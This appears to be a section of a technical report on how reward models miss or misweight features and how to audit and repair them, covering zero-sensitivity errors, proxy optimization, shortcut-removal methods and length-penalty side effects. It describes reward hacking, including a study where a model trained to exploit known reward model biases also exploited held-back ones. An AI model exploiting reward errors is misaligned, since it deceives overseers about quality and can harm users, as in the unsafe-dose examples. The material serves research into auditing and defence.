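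*Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies the first effect in models that turn questions into database queries. Developers often train these models with a reward of 1 if a query returns the right result and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a user asks how many female students are enrolled. One query reads only the table of students, while another also joins an unnecessary table of courses and returns the same count. The second query is slower and more likely to break when someone changes the database, but both earn a reward of 1.

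To measure how well a reward R picks up an error, they compare its average with and without the error:

sensitivity = | E[R | error present] − E[R | error absent] |

Zero sensitivity is a weaker condition than ancillarity, because only the averages have to match, not the whole distributions.

Nair and colleagues' theorem concerns training algorithms that compare each reward with the average reward. These algorithms make a response more likely when the difference, called the advantage, is positive. If the reward's sensitivity to the error is zero, queries with and without the error both have an average advantage of zero. Nair and colleagues conclude that training has no systematic tendency to remove the error.

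They tested this in a simulation with two kinds of error. At the start, 30% of queries had a wrong filter condition, which usually changed the result, and 20% had an unnecessary join, which never did. After 2,000 training steps, 0.4% of queries had a wrong condition, and 20% still had an unnecessary join.

In another version, 30% of the join errors did change the result. Training for 500 steps then reduced join errors to 5.4%. Adding error detectors to the reward reduced them to 2.1%. With detectors that missed 10% of errors and wrongly flagged 20% of clean queries, the figure was 3.3%. The simulated "model" was just two error probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how a language model would behave.

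### Equal averages do not make training neutral

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because an average advantage of zero doesn't guarantee a zero update. The algorithm computes the update by multiplying each response's advantage by the change in parameters that would make that response more likely, then averaging the products.

Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | Probability | Reward |
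|---|---|---|
| Safe dose | 50% | 0 |
| Dangerous dose, confident tone | 40% | 1 |
| Dangerous dose, hesitant tone | 10% | −4 |

The dangerous answers have an average reward of (0.4 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) / 0.5 = 0, the same as the safe one, so the sensitivity is zero. But the answer with the highest reward is dangerous, and a chatbot trained only to maximize reward will eventually give it every time. If each answer has its own adjustable parameter (a logit) and the learning rate is 0.1, the expected first update already raises the share of dangerous answers from 50% to about 50.6%.

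Nair and colleagues acknowledge that an error can become more or less common because it is correlated with other features that affect the reward. They correctly say that this change is not directed at the error, but it could still lead the chatbot to recommend dangerous doses. Their simulation excluded such changes because it generated the two errors independently and gave each its own parameter.

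On average, training neither increases nor reduces an error if the error doesn't affect the reward for any response and the parameters that control it don't affect anything the reward depends on. Language models use the same parameters for many things, so the second condition is unlikely to hold exactly.

The side effects can also be good. In the earlier example where tone was a proxy for dose, 90% of dangerous answers sounded alarming, compared with 10% of the others. If half of a chatbot's answers contained dangerous doses, discarding every answer the tone filter flagged would reduce that share to 10%. If dangerous answers usually sounded calm instead, with the percentages reversed, the same filter would raise the share to 90%.

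### When the ignored feature competes for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the second effect. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the score covers only some of them. The person wants more of each attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once.

In their example, the designers of a recommender system care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The score is the sum of revenue and engagement only. With starting values chosen for illustration, optimizing the score could go like this:

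| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises at first because revenue and engagement started so low. It then falls below its starting point, while the score keeps rising.

The loss is small in this example, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under two conditions, fully optimizing the score can bring the true value below any given level, whichever attributes the score covers. First, pushing the attributes far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one attribute missing from the score must be able to fall far enough.

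This effect doesn't apply equally to every blind spot. Stating a safe dose takes no more words than stating a dangerous one, but asking about a child's weight or warning about drug interactions makes an answer longer. If a reward model gives higher scores to short answers and no credit for warnings, training will tend to remove the warnings. But the theorem describes what happens in the limit, and developers usually stop training long before that and penalize drift from the starting model.

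One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the optimizer keep every attribute outside the score at its current level. A suitably chosen score can then improve only if the true value does. This is hard to do without a complete list of those attributes.

The other remedy is to update the score regularly so that it covers whatever currently matters most. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the optimizer could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the best policy would be to switch the optimizer off immediately. But if the optimizer wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, each round can bring a real improvement. In their model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. For an audit, the main difficulty is that whoever updates the score has to know how much every attribute matters, including those the score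 has missed so far.

### Can exploiting known errors spread to others?

A model might also learn to exploit reward models in general, not only the errors its training rewarded. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents describing 52 supposed reward model biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and it also exploited the few they had held back.

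This shows that exploitation can spread beyond the behaviour that training directly encouraged. It doesn't show that a model will discover unknown errors, because the documents also described the held-back biases. In addition, those biases were features the reward model wrongly rewarded, not ones it was blind to. A blind spot alone gives a model nothing to gain, but it can hide the damage when the model exploits something else. For example, if a reward model overvalues confidence and ignores doses, a chatbot can be rewarded for sounding confident even when the dose it recommends is unsafe.

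### Training a reward model to ignore shortcuts

The obvious repair for a score that relies on length or tone is to train it to ignore them. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this for several features at once with a method called PRISM. It changes the usual penalty for each pair of responses to

−ln σ(gap − λ₁K) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations)

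The gap is the preferred response's lead in score. K is close to 1 if the two responses have similar shortcut features and close to 0 if they differ a lot. Responses with similar shortcut features therefore need a larger gap for the same penalty, which pushes the reward model to find other differences between them. The last term penalizes any correlation between the scores and the shortcut features within a batch of training examples.

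PRISM scored 87.8% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a reward model from the project that assembled PRISM's training data. On RM-Bench, PRISM scored 71.0% and the next best model scored 70.1%. The scores it gave responses on RM-Bench had almost no correlation with their length, tone or sycophancy, unlike those given by an ordinarily trained model.

But on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style, PRISM was right only 46.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 53.0% for the best model in the comparison. So the lack of correlation didn't stop style from misleading it. Zero correlation is also a weaker condition than invariance, as the xor filter showed.

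The method also depends on correctly listing the features that should not affect the score. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate responses for sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness, and treated all three as shortcut features. Penalizing a correlation with helpfulness is strange, because a reward model is supposed to give helpful answers higher scores. The penalties were small, which may be why accuracy still rose.

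A mistake like this could create a blind spot in a safety filter. In the dose-and-tone example, a filter that was trained to ignore tone because it was mistaken for a shortcut could capture at most 0.311 of the 0.811 bits of information about harm.

### Compressing the input

Compression doesn't need a list of shortcuts. Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM*, add a narrow intermediate layer to a reward model. With X for the input, Z for the layer's output and Y for which response people preferred, training tries to maximize

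I(Z; Y) − β × I(X; Z | Y)

The first term rewards the layer for keeping information that predicts people's choices, and the second penalizes it for keeping anything else. Training optimizes an approximation because neither quantity can be calculated directly for long texts.

To test whether InfoRM helps in training, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. It labelled the data for smaller reward models, which they then used to train a language model. With an ordinary reward model, the score from the smaller reward model kept rising late in training while the score from the larger one fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when 25% of the training labels were wrong. In a separate comparison on requests for help, GPT-4 preferred the answers of a model trained with InfoRM 54.5% of the time and those of a model trained with an ordinary reward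 model 12% of the time, and the rest were ties.

Compression is a safety risk because Y records people's preferences, not whether a response is harmful. If annotators overlooked doses, or if both responses in every pair contained the same dose, then doses don't help predict Y and the method favors discarding them. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data might still represent doses in its final activations, so retraining the last layer could be enough to repair it, but compression may remove that information.

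### Replacing one bias with another

A repair can work as intended and still cause a new problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a test with a small Llama model and a Skywork reward model. The researchers subtracted a length penalty from the reward, then trained the language model with three penalty sizes and four random seeds each.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
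| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and more often wrong. Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models tend to score lower. This is plausible, but they didn't check whether the reward model gave confident answers higher scores in this experiment. They also tested only one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

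Sycophancy didn't change significantly in that test, but length and sycophancy can be connected. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. Penalizing length could therefore favour taking the user's side.

Length corrections can also go too far. The researchers tested a published method that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. That calculation pools the responses to all prompts, but a reward model in use usually has to choose between responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlations for the four recent reward models were:

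| Reward model | Before | After | Win rate after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

The dependence on length became stronger in three of the four models, and all four ended up favouring shorter responses. The last column compares responses picked from 64 candidates using the corrected scores with those picked using the original scores, adjusting for length. The differences are small, but two of the models got significantly worse.

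Suppose an auditor pools the responses to all prompts and finds that scores rise by 2 points per extra 100 words, mostly because prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores. Within a single prompt, 100 extra words add only 0.5 points. Subtracting 2 points per 100 words removes the overall trend, but among responses to the same prompt, longer ones now lose 1.5 points per extra 100 words.

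Removing the direction associated with length from the reward model's final activations worked better. It reduced the within-prompt correlation in all five models and improved the win rate in four.

### Why fixed test data cannot show whether a repair worked

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no test on a fixed set of texts can always distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every text. In the proof, a reward model scores each response by adding up its length, confidence and quality, but only quality matters. The repair removes length from the sum. The developers then train one of four starting models, which differ only in how length relates to confidence and quality in their responses.

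If each feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has strength 1, removing length changes the average of each other feature by minus its correlation with length:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
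| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four cases differ only in the model being trained. They use the same original score, repaired score and test texts, so every benchmark result is also the same.

"Substitution" is a slightly misleading name for the third case, because confidence falls. A case counts as substitution if another unwanted feature changes in either direction and quality doesn't improve. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5.

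An auditor can use fixed data to estimate what the trained model would produce if the test texts are a random sample of the starting model's responses and the strength of the drift penalty, β, is known. The auditor weights each response in proportion to exp(score / β), normalized for each prompt. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes, since the sample will contain few of them.

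Benchmarks that check only rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a repair halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but training behaves as if the drift penalty had doubled.

The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that its method had removed a bias without changing another unwanted feature.

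### Adding examples of bad behaviour

If a reward model ignores doses because its training pairs never differ in dose, the most direct repair is to add pairs that do. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue for a similar approach to robot reward models, which learn mostly from successful attempts. They compared three such models with human judgments of robot videos. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of comparisons for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. In one video, a robot spilled nuts beside a plate, and two of the models kept raising the reward.

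People could judge the same videos, so missing information wasn't the problem here. Tian and colleagues gave one of the models examples of failures in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of failures made no significant difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment rewards for those failures improved it by about 10% even on the hardest ones. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the result doesn't show that the model would recognize failures in new tasks.

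The new examples also have to resemble real failures. One of the robot models had trained on artificial failures, made by altering videos of successes, and it still missed real ones. If every dangerous answer in the new data comes from the same template, a reward model can similarly learn to recognize the template rather than the danger. A better dataset for doses would combine varied real answers with pairs that differ only in whether the dose is safe, in both alarming and calm versions.

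Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and add a separate dose checker to the reward, as Nair and colleagues did with their error detectors. Nair and colleagues recommend giving at least half the weight to whether a query returns the right result, so that false alarms never push a correct query below an incorrect one. For medical answers, limiting the dose checker to the other half would be a mistake, because an otherwise excellent answer with a lethal dose would score at least as well as a poor but safe one. The dose penalty should be large enough to outweigh everything the answer does well.

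### Re-auditing after a repair

A re-audit has to cover both the repaired score and the behaviour of a model trained on it. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing a repaired reward model under optimization and tracking features that the repair didn't target. Combined with the earlier tests, this gives the following sequence:

1. **Repeat the controlled edits.** Test the repaired feature and every other feature on the lists of what must and must not change the score. Compare responses to the same prompt, and use a challenger to check whether the repair has removed other safety information.
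2. **Compare the spread of scores.** If the standard deviation has changed, rescale the new scores or adjust the drift penalty, so that a difference in scale doesn't look like an effect of the repair.
3. **Optimize against both scores.** Use the old and new scores to pick the best of many responses, or to train two copies of a model for a short time. Do this with at least two starting models from different families. Picking the best response is cheaper, but it is only a rough guide to what training will do.
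4. **Measure what changed.** Have a judge that played no part in building the score rate the new responses for harm and quality. Also track length, confidence, sycophancy and the features that matter for the particular use, such as dangerous doses and missing warnings.
5. **Audit the score again on the new responses.** Training may have produced kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the original audit, and the score may have blind spots there.
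6. **If the results are worse, try a weaker repair.** For example, subtract 25%, 50% or 75% of the length correction. If one of these improves on the original score, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information, and the developers need a different repair.

Step 4 can take a lot of data. If the old score leads to dangerous doses in 1% of answers and the new one in 2%, an auditor needs about 2,300 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For rare harms, including many prompts that ask about doses is more efficient, as long as both models get the same prompts.

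The auditor should also read a random sample of answers from both models without knowing which score produced them, and add any new difference to the list for the next round.
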